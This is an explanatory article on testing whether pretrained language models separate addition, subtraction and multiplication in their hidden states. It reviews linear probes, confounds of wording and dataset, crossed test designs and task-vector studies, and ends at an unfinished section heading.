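# Do pretrained language models separate arithmetic operations before any tuning? How to test the claim, and what the tests show

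## The claim and what it would take to establish it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During pretraining, its developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word, or fragment of a word, that comes next. Nobody labels the passages by arithmetic operation. One claim is that these networks still learn to separate the operations before anyone tunes them to follow instructions or do arithmetic. If so, problems that call for addition produce activity in one region of a network's internal space, and problems that call for subtraction or multiplication produce activity in others.

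If the claim is right, later tuning draws on an existing distinction between operations rather than having to create one. The answer also matters for monitoring, because a program that tracks a model's internal activity can identify which operation the model is performing only if that activity reflects the operation itself and not just a symbol in the prompt.

### Hidden states and base models

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, give the usual description of a layer. Self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position. Both add their output to what was already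 there, so the vector after layer *l* is

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the output of attention and m_l the output of the feed-forward network. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that recurs in this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of four tokens produces 128 of them. Studies of arithmetic mostly look at the last token, often an equals sign, because the model predicts the answer from the vector at that position. They also need access to the network's internals, which is why most of the evidence comes from open models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

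A base model is a model after pretraining and before instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or tuning for a particular task. This definition can include models that have already trained on instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" then used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. A stage for long documents followed, and only then did post-training begin, with example responses, preference data and reinforcement learning. If a finished base model like this separates operations, the separation could come from the midtraining data rather than from ordinary text, even though the model officially has had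 no tuning. The Olmo team also released intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can examine the model before midtraining.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. The basic linear probe is logistic regression, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write for several labels as

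y ~ softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the hidden state, A is a matrix with one row per label, b is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With three operations and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 3 × 4,096 + 3 = 12,291 adjustable numbers. The researcher fits these on part of the problems and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. If the three operations are equally common, guessing is correct about 33% of the time.

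Only the probe's score on held-out problems counts, because when there are fewer training problems than dimensions, a flat boundary can fit nearly any labelling of those problems, even a random one. The boundary is flat because the probe compares weighted sums. The points where the scores for "add" and "subtract" tie form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a straight line on a sheet of paper. Two classes are linearly separable if a hyperplane can put each on its own side.

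### A running example

The same few problems on the numbers 7 and 5 will serve throughout.

| Format | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 7 + 5 = | 7 − 5 = | 7 × 5 = |
| Number words | seven plus five equals | seven minus five equals | seven times five equals |
| Word problem | Mia has 7 apples and buys 5 more. She now has | Mia has 7 apples and eats 5. She now has | Mia has 7 bags with 5 apples in each. She now has |
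| Invented symbol | 7 # 5 = 12 | 7 # 5 = 2 | 7 # 5 = 35 |

The bottom row shows worked examples. A new problem such as "9 # 4 =" follows them, worded the same way in all three columns. Only the examples determine whether the answer is 13, 5 or 36.

### The plus sign, the topic and the operation

Even if a probe sorted the top row of the table perfectly, that would be almost no evidence for the claim, because the probe may only be detecting the plus sign. The three prompts contain different tokens, which start out as different vectors, and attention can carry that difference to the equals sign whether or not the model ever adds anything.

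A classifier may also be detecting the topic of the text. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish arithmetic equations, some in symbols and some spelled out, from general text and factual questions with numerical answers. Accuracy was 100% at every layer after the initial embedding. The classifiers seem to have found a region for bare equations rather than for arithmetic in general, because grade-school word problems, which require arithmetic, always fell on the language side of the boundary. Symbolic and spelled-out equations could also be separated from each other with 100% accuracy. The three models were instruction-tuned, and the classifiers were trained to identify the topic, not the operation. Since the equations mixed addition, subtraction and multiplication,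 a model that kept no distinction between these operations would give the same result.

The operation is what the model has to do with the 7 and the 5. "Add", "subtract" and "multiply" in this sense are functional concepts, as opposed to concepts of what the inputs are about or which symbols they contain. (Some authors use "operation" more loosely: *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports that kinds of reasoning step are separable in the hidden states of three models, which is a neighbouring claim about a different label.)

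There is decent evidence that a model's processing of an arithmetic operation can be distinguished from its processing of the sign. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five models expressions such as "2 * 1 + 3" and asked either for the result or for the expression spelled out in English. For each task they extracted a circuit, the small share of the network's internal connections that matters most for the output. Calculating and spelling out produced noticeably different circuits even though the signs were the same, while calculating in numerals and calculating in number words produced fairly similar ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the spelling circuit also handled the calculations reasonably well, which the researchers attribute to surplus connections in circuits of a fixed size. The study also doesn't show whether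 models separate addition from subtraction, because it compared calculating with not calculating and each expression mixed operations.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, an operation without a sign, in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* They compared word problems with the same numbers and different verbs, such as "buys" and "eats", and tracked how strongly the hidden state at the last token favoured each operator. In Llama-3 8B, evidence of the right operator appeared around layers 13 and 14, the operands arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. When they overwrote the output of one critical layer with the corresponding output from a problem whose solution was x − y, the model switched from 5 + 3 = 8 to 5 − 3 = 2. This is very direct evidence of a functional concept, but the model was instruction-tuned,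 so the result does not show whether pretraining alone produces that concept.

### Two senses of "manifold"

Papers in this area use the word "manifold" for two different things, and confusing them makes some results look more relevant than they are.

A class manifold is the cloud of hidden states of all inputs that share a label, for example every addition problem in a dataset. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) treats concepts as "point-cloud manifolds" in this sense. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) also uses the term this way, taking the idea from work on vision, where the cloud of dog pictures has to be separated from the cloud of cat pictures. The claim that pretrained models separate arithmetic operations is a claim about class manifolds. Clouds can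 be packed loosely or tightly, and some can be divided only by a curved border. Manifold capacity, which is computed from the geometry of the clouds, measures how easily they separate.

A curved manifold is a smooth shape on which the values of one quantity lie in order. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) surveys reports of numbers on a helix, digits on circles and days of the week on a curve. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examines three-digit addition in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B IT. A linear probe failed at every layer to recover the first digit of the model's answer, while a circular probe did as well as logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression could be expected to do well, because digits on a circle are still linearly separable as classes, since a straight line can separate any one of the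 ten points from the rest.

Finding that a model represents numbers as a helix does not by itself show that it separates operations. The representations of addition problems and subtraction problems could each contain the same helix and overlap completely. They could also sit far apart with no orderly shape within either group.

### Five parts that can fail separately

Read strictly, the claim has five parts.

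1. In a base model, a flat boundary separates the hidden states of addition, subtraction and multiplication problems. This part fails if probes do no better than chance on new problems, or if only tuned models show the separation.
2. The separation follows the operation and not the wording. "7 + 5 =" and the apples Mia buys should fall on the same side. A probe that works on symbols and drops to chance on word problems has learned the symbols.
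3. The model did the work, and the probe merely read the result.
4. Pretraining produced the separation, so a network with the same architecture and random weights lacks it.
5. The model uses the separation. Shifting a hidden state from the addition side to the subtraction side should turn the answer 12 into 2.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) provide the closest evidence on the effect of wording in base models, in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*. They gave three base Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. In Llama-3-8B, they took problems that the model solved in another format but missed in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the solved version into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction,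 and 80 to 85% in multiplication. So late in the network, the format matters less than one might fear. But they analysed each operation by itself, and their probes predicted the numerical answer, so the shared neurons might encode results without separately encoding the operation.

This possibility also makes it hard to tell how much of the separation comes from the model and how much from the probe. If the hidden state at the equals sign held only the two operands and the answer, each as a quantity along its own direction, a linear probe could subtract the operands from the answer. For 7 and 5, this gives 0 for addition, −10 for subtraction and 23 for multiplication, and two cut-off points separate them. The probe would identify the operation with high accuracy from a vector that does not contain it. Hewitt and Liang raised the general question of whether a representation encodes a property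 or the probe has learned the task. They proposed control tasks with random labels to measure how much a probe can learn on its own.

A network with random weights still maps different prompts to different vectors, and Chun and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes can score well on random features. We can therefore learn little about pretraining from a probe's high accuracy on a pretrained model until we run the same probe on the same architecture with random weights.

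Chun and colleagues give a reason to distinguish between information a model uses and information a probe can read. They followed models, mainly the reasoning-tuned Ministral 3 8B, through multi-step logic problems. The clouds for "true" and "false" at a given step separated just before the model wrote that step's result and then collapsed again, while probe accuracy stayed high long afterwards. Evidently, a probe can still read information after the model has finished using it. To show use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by adding a function vector (a vector taken from the model's activity on worked examples of a task), and check whether the answer changes.

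Kumar and colleagues have the best data on how often some parts of such a claim hold while others fail. They tested only base models (GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B) and split each probing result into four claims: that a concept can be read from the activations, that the activations form a specific shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not to a related one, and that the model's output depends on it. They use 23 × 17 = 391 to show how structure can come from a related concept. The final digit, 1, follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the final digit can succeed by detecting the 21. To test for this, they removed the related concepts from the activations and fitted the shapes again.

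Without preprocessing of the activations, 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept passed the readability test. Of the 1,330 cases that received a verdict on ownership (pooled across three preprocessing settings), 81% had inherited their shape from a related concept. Only 46 of the 1,330, about 3.5%, passed all four tests. The researchers call this count conservative, since a case had to clear every threshold, and it depends on which related concepts they listed. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned ones, so a successful intervention does not show that the structure belongs to the labeled concept.

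Their four claims do not address where the structure came from, and their labels covered only quantities within a single operation, such as digits, carries and sums. They did not test whether addition as a whole is separated from multiplication in those three models.

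## Choosing problems that separate the operation from its wording

A probe's score depends on where in the network researchers read the hidden state and which problems they compare. With a poor choice of either, a probe can reach 100% accuracy without detecting the operation.

### Where to read the hidden state

The last token is a better place to probe than the operator, because it can be the same whatever the operation is. Its representation can then reflect the operation only if the network has brought that information there from earlier tokens. A probe on the plus sign in "7 + 5 =" could simply detect the sign, and the word problem about Mia's apples has no operator token.

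Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how it gets there. Three of their four models were base models (GPT-J 6B, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B), and the fourth was a LLaMA tuned on arithmetic. They took two questions with the same operands, for example one asking for the sum of 11 and 7 and another asking for their product. While the model processed the first question, they saved the output of one attention block or feed-forward network at one token. They then pasted it into the model's run on the second question and measured how far the model's prediction moved from 77 towards 18. Their measure for a component z is the indirect effect:

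IE(z) = ½ [ (P\*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P\*(r′)) / P\*(r′) ]

Here r is 18, the answer to the question that supplied the activation, and r′ is 77, the answer to the question the model is currently processing. P and P\* are the model's probabilities before and after the change. The first term grows as 18 becomes more likely, and the second grows as 77 becomes less likely.

The operator had a strong effect in the early feed-forward networks at its own token, then in attention and later feed-forward networks at the last token. Operands followed the same pattern. In GPT-J, their attention effect was high at layers 11 to 18, and their feed-forward effect at the last token peaked at layers 19 and 20. The researchers concluded that early layers process the numbers and the operator, attention carries them to the end of the prompt, and the later feed-forward networks compute the answer.

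They checked the last step by using pairs of operands with the same sum, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the late feed-forward networks dropped sharply, so these networks seem to carry the result. The same check doesn't work for the operator, because changing 11 + 7 to 11 × 7 also changes the answer, and a late effect could come from the answer rather than the operation. Each prompt also contained two solved examples of the operation, so information about the operation may have reached the last token from those examples too.

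The best place for a probe is the last token, after attention has moved the operation there and before the answer can be read from it. For Llama-3 8B, two studies of the instruction-tuned model show roughly which layers these are. Cheng and colleagues found that the operator arrives at layers 13 and 14 in word problems. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained a separate linear probe at each layer to read the sum of bare additions from the last token. Accuracy was near chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19. A probe at layer 14 is therefore much less likely to be reading the answer than a probe at layer 25. However, the sum was already slightly readable after layer 8, and the layers might differ in a base model, so it is safer to report accuracy at every layer than only at the layer with the highest score.

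Yan describes the early layers as encoding the formula's structure, meaning the layout of operands and operators. The probe behind this description used only addition problems, so its results are not evidence about operations, though they could easily be mistaken for it. The probe sorted problems by whether the larger number came first (45 + 23), the smaller number came first (23 + 45), or the same number appeared twice (66 + 66). After training on two-digit numbers, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on four-digit ones by layer 14.

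In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) used a probe on the hidden state at the operator token to predict whether an operator in an expression such as (2 + 3) × 4 comes first or second in the calculation. The sign alone doesn't always determine this. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 100% accurate after the attention block of the first layer. But a probe could get every layout right using only brackets and signs. Four of the six layouts contained brackets, and the operator inside the brackets always comes first, so a probe would only need to detect an open bracket. In the other two, the sign is enough because multiplication or division always comes before addition or subtraction.

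### Equations, questions and word problems

Choosing the right token does not help if the classes differ in their wording. Kisako and colleagues (2025) separated arithmetic from language perfectly, and their six sets of prompts show how much such a result depends on what goes into each class.

| Set | Prompts | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 500, in five languages | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? | Language |
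| Number questions | 200 | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | Language |
| Digit equations | 100 | 3\*1-2=? | Arithmetic |
| Spelled-out equations | 200, in English and Chinese | three times one minus two equals? | Arithmetic |
| Mixed | 200 | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? | Test only |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | A question about how much fabric a robe takes | Test only |

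The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes. It was trained on last-token states from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The number questions show that the classifier isn't just detecting prompts with a numerical answer, and the spelled-out equations show that it isn't just detecting digits.

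The researchers also argue that the classifier's failure at the embedding layer rules out a mere difference in tokens, but it rules out only the last token's own identity as the cue. Most of the prompts end in a question mark, and every question mark has the same vector at the embedding layer, so no classifier could succeed there. One layer later, attention has already mixed in the earlier tokens, so the classifier may still be picking up words like "times" and "minus" from earlier in the prompt. That would explain its perfect accuracy from the first layer onwards.

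Accuracy also doesn't show how far apart two classes are, so the researchers computed the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which compares distances within classes to distances between them. For two classes A and B it is, up to scaling,

GDV = ½ [ d(A) + d(B) ] − d(A, B)

where d(A) is the average distance between two states in A, d(A, B) is the average distance between a state in A and one in B, and the states are first normalized so that scores from different layers are comparable. If the averages within the two classes are 0.5 and 0.7 and the average between them is 1.4, the GDV is 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8. Zero means that the classes overlap completely, and −1 is already a strong separation. GDV and probe accuracy can disagree. If two classes differ slightly but reliably along one direction out of 4,096, a probe can separate them perfectly while their average distances barely differ.

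In Gemma 2, GDV was negative for most pairs of sets at most layers. General text was about as far from equations spelled out in words as from equations written in digits. The word problems and the mixed prompts each formed their own cluster. Both always fell on the language side of the boundary, even though each mixed prompt contains a written-out calculation. The researchers infer that each task format has its own arithmetic region and that there is no universal one.

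This inference goes further than the data. It helps to write the hidden state of a problem in format f with operation k as a sum of parts:

h = m + w_f + o_k + c_fk + e

Here m is the average over all problems, w_f is the shift common to all problems in that format, and o_k is the shift common to all problems with that operation in any format. The term c_fk is specific to the combination, such as subtraction in word problems, and e is everything else, including the particular numbers. The perfect separation of digit equations from spelled-out ones shows that w_f is large enough to detect, but not that o_k is small, because a vector with thousands of coordinates can have a large shift for format in one direction and a smaller shift for operation in another. "7 + 5 =" could be far from the story about Mia's apples and still be on the same side of the boundary between addition and subtraction.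 Kisako and colleagues' classifier could not have detected a shift for operation, because its labels marked the topic and not the operation.

### A label that coincides with the dataset

A probe's result is even harder to interpret when each class comes from its own source. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up this situation in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B, a model trained further after pretraining, 250 questions for each of three supposed reasoning types. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems; the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions; and the abductive ones from αNLI, where the task is to pick the better explanation for two observations. A logistic regression probe on the last input token identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. A probe for the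 source dataset necessarily scored 100% too, because each reasoning type came from a single dataset.

The researchers then tried to remove the influence of format. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, to predict each hidden state from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that format accounted for the entire separation.

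But the accuracy would have dropped in the same way even if the model had represented the three reasoning types perfectly. When each reasoning type has its own dataset, the shifts w_f and o_k always occur together. A regression on the source can only estimate their sum, which is essentially the average hidden state of the class. Subtracting it moves all three class averages to roughly the same point. When classes have identical averages, logistic regression fits best with all weights at zero, so its predictions are no better than chance.

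Suppose every addition problem came from a worksheet and every multiplication problem from a storybook, and that along one direction in the model's representations, the additions averaged 2 and the multiplications 8. Regressing out the source would subtract 2 from the first group and 8 from the second. Both groups would then average 0, whether the original gap of 6 came from the wording or the operation.

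Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations, noting that including the source may remove genuine signal along with the format. They suggest removing only the option count and response length, and leave that analysis to future work. It would be more informative, but it wouldn't remove differences in vocabulary and subject matter. These could be large, since the probe was still nearly perfect when they compared only the two datasets with four answer options. The 33.3% accuracy they report for the option count alone is odd, because only αNLI has two options. A classifier that used the count properly would get all of αNLI right and half of the rest, which is 66.7%.

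Their two other tests are also inconclusive. They compared the model's written reasoning with hand-written descriptions of the three types. It matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, but the match depended on the similarity of hidden states to those descriptions. They also steered the model by adding the difference between two class averages to its hidden states while it answered questions it had got wrong before. It then answered 40.0% correctly, compared with 31.7% when they added random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The test used at most 15 questions, so the difference was little more than one correct answer. A direction could also represent the type of reasoning even if adding it doesn't correct wrong answers.

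The study is still a good warning about how convincing a confounded result can look. The three classes had clearly distinct clusters, different estimated dimensions, and perfect probe accuracy. But a design with one dataset per class can't distinguish format from reasoning, so the study doesn't establish that format was the cause.

### Different steps in the same solution

A test can avoid using a separate dataset for each class by taking all classes from the same texts. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, published in September 2026, does this with passages from models' worked solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-5 labelled each passage with one of eight functions, such as extracting information from the question, recalling a formula, deducing something or doing arithmetic. Its labels agreed with the human majority on 64 of 84 sampled passages. The researchers then fitted a direction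 for each function on training passages and scored the held-out ones.

The measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the right label scores higher than a randomly chosen passage with another label. Chance is 0.5. Some comparison classifiers were trained only on where a passage stood in the solution, and others only on which words it contained.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
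|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B (instruction-tuned) | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Position is a confound here because a solution usually starts by extracting information and ends with an answer. To control for this, the researchers divided the held-out passages from Qwen3-8B into five groups by position and scored the existing probe within each group, where position could hardly help. AUROC stayed between 0.916 and 0.973, although each group had enough passages for only five to seven of the eight labels.

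The control for wording is weaker. A classifier that sees only the words performs almost as well as one that uses hidden states, and the advantage of hidden states is smallest, at 0.041, in the only base model of the three. The comparison also favours the hidden states, because the words-only classifier sees just the passage, while a hidden state can carry information from everything before it. That earlier text seems to matter. When the researchers stopped the first token of a passage from attending to the 30 tokens before it, the token's hidden state matched the passage's label less well. A fairer baseline would also give the words-only classifier the preceding text.

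They did run two more direct tests of wording. Probes remained accurate on passages containing words typical of a different label, with an AUROC of 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. In the other test, they compared each passage with one that had similar words but a different label, and one that had different words but the same label. The probe scores tended to follow the label for all eight functions, but for three, including arithmetic, the confidence interval included zero. Arithmetic also did worst when they restricted the test to 49 passages dense with digits and symbols, although its AUROC was still 0.816.

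The study leaves steering experiments to future work, so it provides no evidence that moving a hidden state along one of these directions changes what the model does next. Its labels are also too coarse to show whether the model separates arithmetic operations, because "10 − 3 = 7" and "10 × 3 = 30" are both labeled arithmetic computation.

### Crossing the operation with the wording

The remedy is to use every operation in every wording. The first three rows of the running example do this. "7 + 5 =", "seven plus five equals" and the story in which Mia buys apples are all additions, and each has a matching subtraction and multiplication. A researcher trains the probe on symbols and number words, then tests it on word problems, which were left out of training. Repeating this with each wording held out in turn is useful because transfer may work in only one direction.

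A probe trained on one wording can use both o_k, the shift common to all wordings, and c_fk, the part specific to that wording. Only o_k helps on an unseen wording. If accuracy drops from 100% to chance on the unseen wording, the probe had learned the training wording. If it drops to 80%, the model seems to have a shared representation of the operation as well as one specific to the wording.

Crossing also makes it safe to remove the influence of format, the step that failed for Sahoo and colleagues. Each wording contains equal numbers of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the operation shifts cancel in its average. Subtracting that average removes w_f and leaves o_k. This is worth doing before a transfer test, because otherwise a probe might learn the right direction and still fail because all the word problems are shifted to one side of its boundary. The subtraction doesn't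 require operation labels for the test wording, but the operations must be equally common in it.

The numbers have to be chosen as carefully as the wording, because they can also reveal the operation. If every problem uses 7 and 5, the operands can't reveal it, but the answers can. This is a serious risk at late layers, where hidden states seem to encode answers in a similar way across operations. A probe that Yan trained to read the hundreds digit of sums also worked on differences and products. (The paper gives conflicting figures for how well it worked: above 80% for multiplication and 60 to 70% for subtraction in one place, and close to 90% for both in another.) A probe meant to identify the operation could therefore rely on the size of the answer, labeling small answers "subtract" and large ones "multiply".

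No single set of problems with positive numbers can balance both operands and answers. If the additions and subtractions have the same average first operand, the sums must average more than that operand and the differences less. A test can use two sets instead, one with balanced operands and one with balanced answers.

| Set | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operands | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
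| Same answer | 7 + 5 = 12 | 17 − 5 = 12 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

A probe that relies on the size of the answer does well on the first set and fails on the second, while one that relies on the size of the operands does the reverse. The test is therefore whether a probe trained on one set succeeds on the other. A probe that passes could still be combining the operands and answer to identify the operation, since the two together nearly always determine it. Reading the hidden state before the answer is present protects against this, backed up by random-label controls on the probe.

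Every prompt should end in the same token. In the running example, the last token is the same within each row, so it can't reveal the operation, but it differs between rows ("=", "equals" and "has"). Adding "Answer:" to every prompt removes this difference, so a failure to transfer is less likely to come from comparing different tokens. Prompt length should also be balanced across operations, because a model may encode how far into the text it is, and the story about bags of apples is longer than the one about eating them. Where lengths can't match exactly, a researcher can compare only prompts of similar length, as the study of worked solutions compared only passages at similar positions.

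In word problems, certain words tend to go with certain operations, so a probe trained on some stories and tested on others may learn that "more" means addition. Reserving some verbs for the test set helps, for example by training on "buys" and "eats" and testing on "finds" and "loses". Misleading stories are an even better test. For example, "Mia has 7 apples, which is 5 more than Tom. Tom has" contains "more" but requires subtraction. A problem with an invented symbol goes further, because the new question doesn't state the operation at all.

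The number of wordings limits what a test like this can show. Ten thousand pairs of operands in three formats give only three tests of transfer to a new format. Versions of the same problem should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, since "7 + 5 =" and "seven plus five equals" share their numbers and their answer. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps all hidden states from one arithmetic expression on the same side. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, 14 of the 608 questions for Qwen3-8B occur on both sides, which is probably too few to matter much.

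A limited search found no study that applies the full design to a base model, with a probe for addition, subtraction and multiplication and a test on an unseen wording, though one may exist. The probe in *Register Tokens* predicts whether the next step is an addition or a subtraction, but the model is a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining many tokens together, and it had already been through reinforcement learning. The signs were also visible in the expression. Among studies of base models, Stolfo and colleagues come closest. They used six question templates for each of the four operations and swapped operators while keeping the operands fixed, but they traced where the information flows and did not test whether a boundary learned on one template holds on another.

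Cheng and colleagues come closest to separating the operation from its wording. They generated 3,600 word problems from 1,200 templates with varied verbs, names, scenarios and sentence structures, and found that transplanting activations worked between problems with letters and problems with numbers. A representation of "subtract" that transfers this way can't consist only of the surface form of one prompt. Their problems would suit a probe on a base model well, but they used instruction-tuned models and didn't train a probe and test it on held-out wordings.

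## Testing operations that the prompt never names

Even a well-balanced set of problems contains signs or verbs that point to the operation, as in "7 − 5 =" or a story about eating apples. The bottom row of the running example removes these. Its three prompts all end in "9 # 4 =" and differ only in the examples before it, so a probe that detects signs or verbs can't tell them apart. If a probe can still identify the operation at the last equals sign, the information must come from the numbers in the examples. Researchers call it in-context learning when a network picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights.

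A probe could still sort the prompts by the size of their answers, because products tend to be large and differences small. Like a test with visible signs, this one therefore needs one set with balanced operands and one with balanced answers. Some examples are ambiguous, since 2 # 2 = 4 fits both addition and multiplication, and 3 # 0 = 3 fits both addition and subtraction. A powerful probe might also itself infer the operation from the operands and answers, which is a reason to run controls on the probe.

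### Hidden operators in a base model

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran such a test with bitwise operators, which combine two binary numbers digit by digit. Each prompt gave a few examples, each with two five-digit binary numbers and a result, followed by a new pair. The prompts never named the operator. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as pretrained. Meta uses the name "Llama-3.1-8B" for the base model and adds "Instruct" for the tuned version.

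| Operator | A digit of the result is 1 if | 10110 and 01100 give | Share of 1s with random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both digits are 1 | 00100 | 25% |
| NOR | neither digit is 1 | 00001 | 25% |
| OR | at least one digit is 1 | 11110 | 75% |
| NAND | the digits are not both 1 | 11011 | 75% |
| XOR | exactly one digit is 1 | 11010 | 50% |
| XNOR | the digits are the same | 00101 | 50% |

A seventh class, Null, used random digits as results, so there was no operation to infer. The researchers built a parallel set of tasks from newspaper sentences, in which the model had to return the first noun, verb, adjective, adverb, preposition or pronoun without being told which.

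They measured separation with a score called Task Decodability. For each task, they collected 100 hidden states from one layer, at the token just before the answer. They then took one state at a time, found the 10 closest among all the others, and predicted its task by majority vote. If six of the ten neighbours came from AND prompts, the prediction was AND. The score is the share of correct predictions:

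TD = (1/N) Σ 1[predicted task = true task]

Here N is the number of states, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers computed the score at every layer and used the layer where it peaked, layer 13 of 32 for the operators and layer 15 for the parts of speech. Cheng and colleagues found information about the operator appearing at about the same depth in a tuned relative of the model when they tested it on word problems.

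The score rose with the number of examples, but much more for some operators than for others. With 10 examples, AND and OR formed clear clusters, while XOR and XNOR still overlapped with Null. Tasks with higher scores also had higher accuracy. The same correlation appeared in Llama-3.1-70B and in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, where AND, NAND, OR and NOR again did best.

The last column of the table suggests a less interesting explanation for part of this. XOR and XNOR are the operators whose results contain as many 1s as random digits do. A hidden state that recorded only how common 1s were in the examples would therefore separate AND from OR but leave XOR, XNOR and Null mixed together. If a classifier sorted the seven classes perfectly by their share of 1s and guessed within each group, its accuracy would be 3/7, or 0.43. Han and colleagues report the same average score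 for the untuned model with four examples. The match could be a coincidence, since four examples contain only 20 result digits, too few for perfect sorting. Even so, the average doesn't show that the model distinguishes AND from NOR.

Accuracy is slightly better evidence. A model that used only the share of 1s could answer 00000 for AND and NOR and 11111 for OR and NAND, and be right 24% of the time on those four. Over all six operators, this strategy would average about 17%. The model averaged 26%, so it probably used more than the share of 1s for at least some operators. Choosing inputs so that every operator's examples contain the same number of 1s would show whether it did.

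A low score also doesn't prove that the operators are inseparable. Like the GDV, the score depends on distances across all dimensions. Much of that distance may reflect the particular input numbers, so the score can miss a small but reliable difference between operators that a linear probe would find.

### Does better separation cause better answers?

In the first of two causal tests, the researchers overwrote the hidden state with the average state from either prompts where the model had inferred the task correctly or Null prompts. For well-separated tasks such as AND, OR and noun, the average from correctly inferred prompts improved performance by up to about 14%, and the Null average reduced it by up to about 15%. For overlapping tasks such as XOR and preposition, the changes were only about 2% and 6%.

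In the second, they trained the model further on 10,000 examples, changing either its first 10 layers or its last 10. If early layers identify the task and later ones carry it out, training the early layers should help more.

| Llama-3.1-8B, four examples | TD, parts of speech | Accuracy | TD, bitwise operators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
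| First 10 layers trained | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last 10 layers trained | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Task named in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Training the first 10 layers helped more, but this doesn't isolate the effect of separation, because changes to the early layers affect everything that later layers receive, including how the network represents the binary digits. Training the last 10 layers could not have changed the nearest-neighbour score, because layers 13 and 15 come before them, but it still raised accuracy on the operators from 26% to 66%. The later layers must therefore have received information about the operator that the score did not capture, or that appeared after layer 13.

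In the bottom row, naming the task raised the score to 0.97 for parts of speech, but accuracy reached only 34%, so clear separation is not enough for good performance. Han and colleagues also warn that the scores in this row may reflect the added words, since operators were already easy to decode in the first layers. Hiding the operator is meant to avoid this problem.

The researchers tested saved versions of OLMo-7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from step 1,000 to step 500,000 to see how the score changed during pretraining. The score and accuracy rose gradually together. The figures average over operators and parts of speech, so they don't show when any one operator became separable.

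### Small networks trained from scratch

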